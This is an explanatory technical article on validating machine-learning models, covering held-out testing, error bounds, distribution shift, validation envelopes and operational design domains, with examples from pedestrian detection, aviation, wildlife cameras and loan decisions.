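# Calibration and validation envelopes for machine-learning models: what testing on recorded data covers and what it leaves out

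## What does it mean to validate a machine-learning model?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers on a large collection of recorded cases. Because nobody wrote the resulting rule, engineers cannot check it line by line. They instead test the finished model by running it on recorded cases that were not used in training and counting its mistakes.

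In classical statistics, as *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) notes, validation often meant checking that a model's parameters are stable and statistically significant. In machine learning, a model is valid if it keeps its performance on new, independent data from the population of interest. Requirements are stricter in some engineering fields. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of models of how large computing sites behave on the power grid, holds that no model is credible in general. It counts a validation as successful only if the model stays frozen, the comparison data are independent and held out, the acceptance criterion was set before the test, and the claim covers one stated use.

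### A pedestrian detector and its data

One example is a camera-based pedestrian detector for a car. Its input is a single image of the road ahead, and its output is a yes or no for whether a pedestrian is present, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The label is the correct answer for that image, usually supplied by a person who looked at it. Real detectors also draw a box around each pedestrian, but this example leaves the boxes out.

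The engineers split their labelled recordings into three parts. They fit the model to the largest part, the training set. They use the calibration set for adjustments after training, such as choosing the confidence above which the car should brake, or correcting confidences that are too high. They leave the test set, here 10,000 images, untouched until the detector is final. Suppose the detector then gets 300 of the 10,000 wrong, an error rate of 3%.

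The names vary between fields. Many machine-learning authors call the calibration set the "validation set", although it is used to tune the model. In the data-centre review, "calibration" means fitting a model's parameters to measurements, which is closer to training in machine learning.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents a careful split of the data for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its developers trained the detector on about 80% of their development images and used the other 27,843 to set the confidence threshold at 0.448. They kept a separate set of 139,526 images for internal testing and another of 208,884 for a final check by engineers from another company who had not helped build the model. They put all frames from one video in the same part of the development data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a model trained on one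 can't be fairly checked on the next. They also used different simulated people in each data set, so that nobody from the training images reappeared in a test.

What may be the first train-test split also divided the data by source. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces it to Woody Bledsoe, who worked with a Bell Labs collection of handwritten characters from the late 1950s. He used characters from 40 of the 50 writers for training and those from the other 10 for testing.

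### Why a held-out score predicts future performance

Predicting a model's performance on next year's images from its performance on 10,000 old ones assumes that all the images are independent draws from the same distribution. A distribution here is the full list of possible image-and-label pairs and the frequency of each.

Grant the assumption, and the rest is short. Fix the detector. On each test image it is either wrong (count 1) or right (count 0), and the chance of a 1 is the same on every draw. Call that chance R; it is the detector's true error rate under the distribution. The test score, R̂, is an average of n such draws, so its expected value is R. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, then limits how far R̂ is likely to stray from R. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the guarantee for held-out data by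 this route, and *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) writes the upper limit out. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.012, so the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the detector's true error rate is below 4.2%. Halving this margin takes four times as many images. The formula doesn't depend on how the detector works or how many parameters it has, so the method suits models whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

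The margin is valid only if every part of the assumption holds, and video data are most likely to violate independence. If the 10,000 images come from 200 drives of 50 frames each, and the frames within a drive tend to succeed or fail together, it is safest to treat each drive's average as one observation. Then n is 200, and the margin grows from 1.2 to 8.7 percentage points.

The detector must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. Developers rarely manage this, because they test, adjust, and test again on the same images. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that the model is then no longer independent of the held-out set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calculates the effect. For k models chosen in advance, the margin grows only with √(log k / n), but for models chosen using earlier scores it can grow with √(k / n), which is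 far worse. The textbook demonstrates this with k detectors that guess at random. It keeps those that happened to score above 50% on the test set and combines them by vote. The vote scores clearly better than chance on that test set but no better than chance on other data.

This worst case seems uncommon in practice. Researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused image benchmarks. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, so the progress measured over years of reuse was real. But every model scored substantially lower on the new images. The textbook takes this drop as a sign that models transfer poorly even to a data set built in much the same way. If so, the "same distribution" part of the assumption is a bigger concern than test-set reuse.

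If all the parts hold, the engineers have an average over the recorded distribution, with a margin of error, but no figure for any particular condition. For example, if 100 of the 10,000 test images come from night drives, a detector with a 3% error rate could fail on all 100 of them and on 200 of the other 9,900. Scoring the night images separately would reveal this failure, but with only 100 images the margin of error is 12 points, too wide to confirm that a detector is good at night.

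SMIRK's pedestrian detector had a low miss rate overall but a high one for a small subgroup of images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a fairness analysis of pedestrian detectors, computes the miss rate (the share of pedestrians present that a detector fails to find) both overall and for each subgroup, and the same can be calculated from SMIRK's published counts. Over the whole internal test set, the detector missed 191 of 135,139 pedestrians, or 0.14%. Among the 778 images in which the pedestrian was partly out of frame, it missed 169, or about 22%. About 0.6% of the images therefore account for almost nine-tenths of the misses. The developers found this because they had decided beforehand to score those images separately.

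A test score can be used to estimate two different averages. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a language model's benchmark accuracy, which is its performance on the fixed questions in a test, from its generalized accuracy, which is its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need a wider margin of error because the test questions are themselves a sample, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly in the wider population. Only generalized accuracy is useful for the pedestrian detector, because the car will never encounter the 10,000 test images again. Even so, generalized accuracy covers only images similar to those in the test.

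### Three ways the distribution can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the recorded distribution (the frequencies in the data used to build and test a model) and the deployment distribution (the frequencies where the model is used). The standard classification of shifts factors the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in two ways. The first is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), the frequency of each input times the chance of each label given that input. The second is p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x | y), the frequency of each label times the distribution of inputs with that label. Each named shift changes one factor and keeps the other factor in that product fixed.

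In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. For the detector, the obvious case is night, when images look different but a person in the road is still a pedestrian. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and ran them, without adaptation, on images of fog, rain, snow and night. At night, detection performance fell by up to 62.90% of its clear-weather score. Some of that drop may have other causes, because the clear images and the bad-weather images come from different collections, and collections differ in more than weather. Still, a test on the 3,563 clear images held out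 from the first collection could not have revealed such a drop.

Covariate shift can raise a model's error rate even when no new kinds of image appear. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a population as a weighted mixture of sub-populations and calls a change in the weights sub-population shift. The detector discussed earlier fails on every night image and on 2% of the rest. Its error rate is 3% when 1% of driving is at night. At a delivery firm that does 30% of its driving at night, the error rate is about 31%, although the detector is no worse than before under either condition.

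Label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, changes how often each outcome occurs, while the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before. For example, a street may have fewer pedestrians in the school holidays than in term time, though they look alike in both periods. Suppose the detector finds 96% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 2% of empty images. About 92% of its alarms are correct if 20% of images contain a pedestrian, but only about 33% are correct if 1% do. A test set therefore can't show how trustworthy an alarm is on the road unless pedestrians appear in the same share of images in both. Test sets often have a very different share, and 96.9% of SMIRK's internal test images contain a pedestrian.

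Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and correct answers, so the same input now has a different correct answer. In credit scoring, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), a common cause is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which applicants with the same file as last year's good customers stop repaying. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) adds that concept shift can arise wherever classes depend on a frame of reference. For the detector, a regulator might rule that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians, which would make some of the old labels wrong even though the camera's images haven't changed.

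*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental comparison of types of dataset shift, calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learning system, because nothing in the training data constrains how the relation between images and labels might change. It is also hard to notice because, in the pure case, the stream of images stays the same and only fresh labels can reveal the shift.

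Real changes usually combine more than one kind of shift. At night, for example, images are darker and there are fewer pedestrians. Distinguishing the kinds still helps engineers decide what to collect: images from the new condition for covariate shift, an estimate of the new pedestrian frequency for label shift, and new labels for concept shift.

### The validation envelope and what it leaves out

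A model's validation envelope is the range of conditions covered by its test evidence. The term is not standard, and related fields use others. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024), on simulators for automated driving, uses "validity domain" but accepts "validity frame" as an alternative, and *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) uses "validity frame". *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) defines a stricter "competence envelope", within which both the model's predictions and the accompanying explanations must have guarantees.

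The nearest engineering term to "validation envelope" is "operational design domain" (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is specified to work. SMIRK's ODD is limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daytime weather, at no more than 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. A validation envelope differs from an ODD because it depends on evidence. Developers can add rain to an ODD just by writing it into the specification, but they need recordings and a test to bring it inside the envelope. Under University of York guidance on assuring machine-learning systems, the evidence should cover all the operating conditions of the intended use, which in effect means that the envelope should contain the ODD.

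Within the envelope, the engineers want both a low error rate and calibration, which means that the detector's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the images to which it assigns an 80% probability of containing a pedestrian, about 80% should contain one.

Even a broad envelope tends to leave out combinations of factors, rare events and adversarial conditions. Combinations and rare events are missing because there is too little data. Suppose that in a test set of 10,000 recorded images, 5% are from night, 5% show rain and 5% show a half-hidden pedestrian, all independently. Each condition then appears in about 500 images, but all three appear together in only one or two. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 images will most likely not appear in the test set. Both combinations and rare events occur at some frequency in the world, however low, so longer or better-targeted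 recording would eventually capture them.

An adversarial condition has no such frequency, because its probability depends on the model under test and on who wants it to fail. For example, someone studies a detector, finds a pattern that makes it overlook a person, and prints the pattern on a jacket. The pattern then appears on the road because the detector has that weakness. *SoK* (2026), a study of how products fail evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT security, describes why this is difficult for certifiers. They test each claim on a list, but the characteristic failures of a learned component are "discovered rather than specified". Retraining also changes the model's weights, and possibly which patterns work, so a record of attacks on last year's detector may be a poor guide to attacks on this year's.

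## What does a validation envelope cover, and how is it drawn?

Engineers can draw an envelope by listing the conditions the system must handle in its intended use, or by marking out the conditions for which they have recorded data. Aviation and driving have mostly started from the intended use, and chemistry from the data. A machine-learning model needs both boundaries, and they seldom coincide.

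### Flight envelopes, design domains and applicability domains

A flight envelope is the set of combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft type should be able to fly. Flying outside it is usually dangerous. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) plots a made-up example with altitude on one axis and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) on the other. The envelope is an irregular hexagon rather than a rectangle because the permitted speeds depend on the altitude.

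*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) traces the term operational design domain (ODD) to road-vehicle safety, where an ODD's conditions include weather, place and time of day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now applies the term to any system with an AI component. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) split an ODD into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters and the range of each, such as a car's speed and its turning radius. The ontology describes how the parameters constrain one another. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. Kaakai and colleagues also include parameters for the health of the system itself, such as whether it has to keep working after a sensor fails.

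Chemists use a similar concept, the applicability domain, for models that predict a compound's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. The domain is the region of chemical space, set by the compounds in the model's training data, in which its predictions are considered reliable. OECD guidance on validating these models for regulatory use requires a clearly defined domain. There is no single accepted way to compute one, but the common methods fall into a few families, which also work for other kinds of model.

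### Four ways to draw the boundary

Suppose the makers of a pedestrian detector describe each recorded drive by two numbers, the air temperature and the height of the sun above the horizon. They recorded in winter, at −10 to 0 °C with the sun at 5 to 20 degrees, and in summer, at 20 to 30 °C with the sun at 40 to 60 degrees. They want to know whether two new drives are inside the envelope. One crosses a snowy mountain pass in spring, at −5 °C with the sun at 55 degrees and strong glare off the snow. The other is at 10 °C with the sun at 35 degrees.

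The simplest envelope is a box, defined by the lowest and highest recorded value of each variable. A new case x is inside if a_j ≤ x_j ≤ b_j for every variable j. Both new drives are inside, since the box covers temperatures from −10 to 30 °C and sun elevations from 5 to 60 degrees, but no recorded drive was both cold and under a high sun. A box limits each variable separately, so it includes corners that hold no data. The winter and summer recordings together occupy only about a sixth of this box's area.

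The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the recorded points. In two dimensions it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. A new case is inside if it is a weighted average of recorded cases:

x = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights adding up to 1

The hull is about half the size of the box, and the mountain pass falls outside it. The mild day falls inside because it lies between the winter and summer clusters, although nobody recorded a drive like it. *Everything all at once* (2025), a statistical paper on mixtures of environmental exposures such as pesticides, warns that a hull can contain regions like this, where there is little or no data.

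The third method estimates how densely the recordings fill each part of the chart. Kernel density estimation places a small bump K on every recorded point and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/N) · Σ K(x − xᵢ)

A new case is inside the envelope if p̂(x) is at least some threshold. The fourth method measures the distance from the new case to the nearest recorded one, or to the nearest few, and accepts the case if that distance is at most r. With moderate settings, each of these two methods excludes both new drives.

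Density and distance can therefore detect holes that a hull covers up, but someone has to choose their settings. If r is tiny, the envelope breaks up into islands around single recordings, and if it is large, the islands merge and the gap between winter and summer closes. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that a measure built from spheres around the samples is highly sensitive to the radius and can even put coverage above 100%. The units matter too, because calculating a distance requires deciding how much a degree Celsius counts relative to a degree of sun height. A common way to set the threshold is to hold back some recordings and choose the value at which, say, 95% of them fall inside.

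Any of the four methods can use either the training data or the test data. An envelope around the training data shows where the model had examples to learn from. A validation envelope should go around the test data, because that is where someone checked the model's outputs. Under EASA's guidance, the test set should likewise cover the whole ODD.

Engineers can also use physical reasoning to remove the corners of a box. Stefani and colleagues do this for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to change their vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. Two aircraft that are a few seconds from their closest point can only collide if their altitudes are already similar, so engineers don't need to test combinations of little time and a large height difference. Rules like this reduced the space to verify by roughly 60%.

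### One point, several domains

A system usually has more than one domain. In the example from Kaakai and colleagues, the hexagonal flight envelope belongs to the whole aircraft. The designers assign takeoff to one component, made up of a machine-learning model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The component's specified domain runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recorded takeoffs from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level.

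The component's domain can also turn out to be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so if airlines use the component in them, the domain in operation extends to perhaps Mach 0.5. The same point can then have a different status in each domain:

| Takeoff condition | Model's domain | Component's domain as specified | Component's domain as operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | on the edge | inside | inside |
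| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | outside | at a corner | on the edge |
| Mach 0.5 at −1,300 ft | outside | outside | at a corner |
| Mach 0 at 15,000 ft | outside | outside | outside |

The second row matters most for the design, because the component must accept this takeoff but must not pass it to the model, so it needs another way to handle it. The last row is in the kind of empty corner that a box includes, because an aircraft at Mach 0 is standing on a runway and no runway is that high.

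Some inputs pass a boundary check even though they belong outside the boundary. A scaling error can turn a record from 20,000 feet into one from 2,000 feet, which looks like an ordinary takeoff. A missing parameter is harder to notice. In another of the paper's examples, the model receives Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, well within its domain, but gives the response suited to Mach 0.225 because the designers left air temperature, which affects the Mach number, out of the domain's description. Monitoring may not catch this, because a system that measured the relevant quantity would already have it as a parameter.

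*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of prediction geometrically. Interpolation is prediction inside the hull, extrapolation is prediction outside it but along directions in which the data vary, and hyperpolation is prediction in a direction in which the data do not vary. If every recorded takeoff were at 15 °C, they would all lie on one flat sheet in a chart with temperature as a third axis, and a takeoff at 30 °C would lie off that sheet. None of the four methods can exclude the 30 °C takeoff using only altitude and Mach number.

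### Envelopes derived from records

Experts usually write an ODD early in a project, but for complicated surroundings they may not know how the parameters constrain each other. Christensen and colleagues derive the ODD from recordings instead, with a method that combines density and distance. Each recorded state xᵢ gets an affinity function αᵢ, which is 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 further away. The functions are wider where recordings are dense and narrower around isolated ones. The affinity of a new state is

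α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

and the state is inside if α(x) reaches a threshold. For example, two nearby recordings that contribute 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The threshold comes from held-out recordings: the engineers decide what share of valid states they are willing to exclude by mistake, such as 10%, and set it accordingly.

The researchers tested this on recorded states from the vertical part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They cut one region out of the data and checked how often each method still counted points from that region as inside. The convex hull did so for 54.7% and the affinity method for 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the researchers also supplied the region's points as examples to exclude. The advantage depends on the shape of the domain. On an artificial ring-shaped domain, the two methods overlapped the true region about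 equally well, although the hull's errors were inside the hole and the affinity method's were in a thin band around the edge.

Each of these boundaries only shows whether an input is inside or outside. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that an ODD should also specify the probability of each input. A trained model that no longer changes is always right or always wrong on a given input, so its true error rate is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Two operators with the same ODD can therefore see different error rates from the same model, as the delivery firm that drives more at night did.

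Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, includes probabilities in the description of an operational design domain. Engineers first list the things that can occur and their properties, such as seasons, weather and signals beside a railway track. They then state how often each value occurs on its own and describe the dependencies as functions, for instance that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations, and testers can use these to draw representative cases.

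He shows why this matters with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and accuracy on that mix is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results to match the German ratio.

EASA asks for data with two qualities, which *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) calls completeness, meaning that the data span the combinations in the ODD, and representativeness, meaning that they follow its distribution. These aims conflict. Stefani and colleagues want the tests to include every relevant combination, however unlikely, while Wiesbrock objects that tests chosen for their combinations have no connection to how often situations occur.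 *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) allows developers to over-represent difficult or critical situations in training but calls for expected proportions when they measure operational performance. If the frequencies are known, testers can reduce the conflict by covering the conditions evenly and weighting the results afterwards, though the weighted average is a guess if the frequencies are guesses.

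### The helicopter weight estimator

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes an envelope for a model intended for real aircraft. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so the model estimates the weight during takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. It reads each parameter at 25 time steps, two per second. The envelope, called the operational design domain (ODD), is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.

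The developers can make the domain smaller than the sensors' ranges where the data may be too sparse or the model may behave poorly. Their rules can combine parameters, for example by rejecting an input if one parameter is below a limit while another is above one, and so can cut a corner off the box. If an input breaks a rule, the component marks its output as invalid. The paper gives the rules with symbols in place of actual limits, so it shows how the developers treat data gaps but not where the gaps are.

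On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% of the maximum takeoff weight, against a permitted 3%. The developers had calculated that 1,811 samples would be enough to estimate the average error to within 5% of its value, with 99% confidence. That calculation does not ensure that the samples reach every part of the box. Splitting the range of each of the 14 parameters into low and high gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. If each takeoff is counted in one combination, 2,110 takeoffs can reach at most 13% of them, though many of the combinations are physically impossible.

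### Why the convex hull fails in high dimensions

The estimator's input has 14 × 25 = 350 numbers, and a camera image can have hundreds of thousands. With so many dimensions, a hull drawn around the raw inputs excludes almost every new input. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) state this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* for any data set with more than about 100 dimensions and a realistic number of examples.

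A new point is outside the hull if it lies beyond every recorded point in some direction. In two dimensions, a few hundred recordings are enough that a new point rarely has such a direction. In hundreds of dimensions there are so many more directions to try that it almost always has one. Similarly, over 99% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies within the outermost 5% of the radius, so nearly every random point in the ball is close to the surface, where few other points surround it.

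The paper cites a theorem for N points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside their convex hull tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if it is smaller. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. Real data are not spread evenly through a ball, but *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that the number of points needed also grows exponentially with d for other families of distributions.

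Natural images don't fill the space of all possible pixel values. They vary in a limited number of ways, so they might lie on a curved surface of low dimension. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether this kind of structure reduces the number of examples needed, using artificial data on a single winding curve, where one number is enough to locate any point. The number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the curve.

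Balestriero and colleagues also looked at the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet uses to represent each image. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. With 20 numbers it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) had already found that test images for standard classifiers lie outside the hull both in pixels and in learned representations. Since such classifiers can do well on these images, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will be right.

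Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts that new points can fall outside the hull of the recorded data, but not that networks are therefore extrapolating. If two recorded points lie on a bend in a road, their hull is the straight line between them. A new point on the bend is off that line, even though it lies between the two recordings along the road. On this view, the hull should be drawn using position along the road.

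To find such coordinates, he trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs and took the 128 numbers in the last layer before the output. A second network compressed these to a few numbers and rebuilt the 128 from them. With only four or eight compressed numbers, the original network could still classify as accurately as before from the rebuilt numbers, and the vast majority of test images lay inside the training hull in that compressed space.

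This result depends on the compression. Balestriero and colleagues had already applied eight dimension-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the hull of all the others, but the flattened pictures no longer showed this. The unchanged accuracy partly answers this concern, since it means the compressed data keep the information the classifier needs. Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding is more useful for drawing an envelope. Accuracy had no obvious relation to whether a test image was inside the hull, but it was related to how close the image was to training images, and more strongly in better networks. He studied only small networks and two simple image collections.

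Both sides thus give engineers reason not to use a hull of raw inputs as the boundary. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that such a hull may be too conservative in high dimensions and discusses an enlarged one. Engineers can instead measure distance in the network's learned representation. But a network trained to separate pedestrians from empty roads may discard details it did not need for that task, so an unfamiliar scene can end up close to familiar ones. Engineers can also return to a few named conditions, such as light, rain and distance, where all four methods are practical, though the result then depends on whether they named the conditions that matter.

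### Specified and evidenced envelopes

An operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions a system is meant to handle, and a validation envelope covers the conditions for which there is evidence. We can roughly measure the gap between them in the collision-avoidance data because the specified ranges are known. Christensen and colleagues used a million check points to compare the known ODD with one they had derived from 622,110 recorded states. Over 99% of the points in the derived ODD were also in the known one, but the derived ODD contained only 59% of the points in the known one, and only 46% for the horizontal part of the system. A strict threshold explains part of the shortfall, but even the loosest threshold gave only 63% and 66% respectively. The main reason is that large parts of the specified domain contain no recorded states. Half the check points were deliberately placed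 close to recordings, so the share of the whole domain with data nearby is probably lower than these figures.

Even the derived ODD is only an upper limit on the evidenced envelope, because it shows where recordings exist and includes any dangerous conditions that were recorded. Stefani and colleagues count a cell of the ODD as covered once a single executed scenario falls in it, but they point out that a fault in that cell can still go undetected. A cell belongs in the evidenced envelope only if it has enough test cases to estimate an error rate and that rate is acceptable.

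When a specified condition lacks evidence, developers can collect more data, narrow the specification, or keep the condition and have something other than the model handle it, as in the example of takeoffs below sea level. Comparing the specification with the evidence would not reveal the cargo aircraft's takeoffs at Mach 0.5, because they are outside both. The designers would learn of them only from records of actual use.

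## Why do recorded data differ from the conditions of use?

Records of actual use would have shown the cargo aircraft, but such records also have gaps. People decide where to put a camera, whose outcome to follow up, which items to discard and how to label the rest. Each decision changes the recorded distribution, which can therefore differ from the deployment distribution even if nothing in the world has changed.

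### Where the cameras stood

Biologists photograph wildlife with motion-triggered cameras called camera traps. Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, trained a network to recognise 58 species or groups of species in images from 18 studies across 10 US states. They trained it on a random 90% of nearly 3 million images and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy was 96.8%. They then tested it on four collections from places that were not in the training data. Accuracy was 91.3% in Saskatchewan, 56.2% and 50.7% in two American collections, and 36.3% in Missouri.

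A fixed camera always records the same background, and a random split puts images from the same camera in both the training and the test set. Networks process the whole image, so biologists suspect that they partly learn the background instead of the animal. Consistent with this, accuracy in new places rose as Tabak and colleagues added more studies to the training data. A second network with an easier task, detecting only whether an image contains an animal, also transferred better. It scored 97.3% on held-out images and between 90.6% and 94.1% in New Zealand, Tanzania and South Africa.

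The team also deliberately changed the species frequencies. Cattle made up 51% of the original 6.3 million images, so the researchers allowed at most 100,000 images of any species from one location, which cut the share of cattle to about 10%. This stops cattle from dominating the training, but the 96.8% then applies to a mix of animals that may not match the mix at any real site.

Photographs on the web come from wherever people happened to be carrying a camera. Records on iNaturalist, a website where volunteers upload and identify wildlife pictures, cluster near roads, settlements and tourist routes. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of vertebrate species that occur in Colombia. The model named the exact species in 9.5% of them and did better on species with more public photographs. Among mammals, an increase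 of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of public photographs was associated with about three times the odds of a correct answer.

The study made the model name a species every time and gave little-photographed groups as much weight as popular ones, so the 9.5% is not an estimate of accuracy in the field. The size of the trend is also uncertain, because the paper's fitted accuracy of 41% for rarely photographed mammals is hard to reconcile with the model's 17.2% on all the mammal pictures. However, the trend ran in the same direction for versions of Claude and Gemini.

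### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. This is an example of the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a loan. A loan officer reads each file, which records whether the applicant's income is steady or irregular, and then interviews the applicant. The interview affects her decision, but she doesn't write down what she learns. The last column of the table shows what the bank would never find out.

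| Income in the file | Granted | Repaid | Refused | Would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 800 | 760 (95%) | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| Irregular | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 940 (94%) | 1,000 | 570 (57%) |

A model trained on the granted loans gives steady earners a 95% chance of repaying and irregular earners 90%, so it predicts that everyone will repay. On held-out granted loans, it is right 94% of the time, and its probabilities match the observed frequencies. On the refused applicants, it would be right only 57% of the time. If the bank replaces the officer with the model and lends to everyone, 490 of the 2,000 borrowers default, compared with 60 of 1,000 under the officer.

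Testing on more granted loans would only narrow the margin of error around the 94% accuracy measured on such loans. From its own records, the bank can conclude only that accuracy over all applicants is between 47%, if every refused applicant would have defaulted, and 97%, if every one would have repaid.

The problem arises because the officer used information from the interview that the file does not record, so the relation between file and repayment differs between the applicants she approved and those she refused. Moving from granted loans to all applicants is therefore a concept shift, even though neither the economy nor the applicants have changed. If she had decided from the file alone, approved and refused applicants with the same file would have repaid equally often, and the model's estimates would hold for every kind of file that she sometimes approved.

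The bank could detect this by lending to a random sample of the people the officer refuses. Among 100 such loans, it should see about 43 defaults. The margin of error is about 10 points, small enough to rule out the 6% default rate on the loans she granted. The bank would have to absorb the losses from those defaults.

Police records have the same gap. New York's "stop-and-frisk" data record whether a pedestrian carried a weapon only for people whom officers stopped. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict this outcome for people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon. Black people in these records were five times less likely than white people to have one, which suggests that officers stopped them on weaker grounds. The models performed worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, although these groups made up more than 90% of the stops, and training only on the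 groups with the worst results did not help. Koh and colleagues conclude that the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. If so, more records of the same kind would not solve the problem. Such records also could not show how a model would perform on people whom officers did not stop.

### What cleaning removes

People who build data sets usually discard items that are unreadable, extreme or disputed. The best measurement of how this affects test scores comes from the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, on which every model scored lower than on the originals.

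In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, trying to repeat the original procedures exactly. They drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection, Tiny Images. They had found CIFAR-10 convenient because of its detailed labels and good documentation (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). For ImageNet, they returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr and collected 10,000 images uploaded at around the same time as the originals, because things such as cars and mobile phones look different now. They also gave labellers the original instructions. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set, where the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

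They divided the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = effect of reusing the old test set + difference between the two distributions + chance

With 10,000 images, chance can shift accuracy by about one point either way. Later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If reuse of the old test set were the main cause of the gap, these models should have gained less on the new images, because their developers had had more opportunity to tune them to the old ones. The difference between the distributions is therefore the most likely cause, although this comparison would not reveal a fixed penalty from reuse that affected all models equally.

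The researchers then tested whether the cleaning step explained the difference. At least ten paid workers had looked at each candidate image for ImageNet, and the share who accepted it as an example of its class measures agreement. The researchers built three test sets with different levels of agreement from one pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Compared with the original test set, models scored 2.1 points higher on the set with 93% average agreement, 3.2 points lower on the set with 85%, and 11.8 points lower on the set with 73%. The choice of cleaning rule thus changed the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and the strongest of nearly all the convolutional networks in the study.

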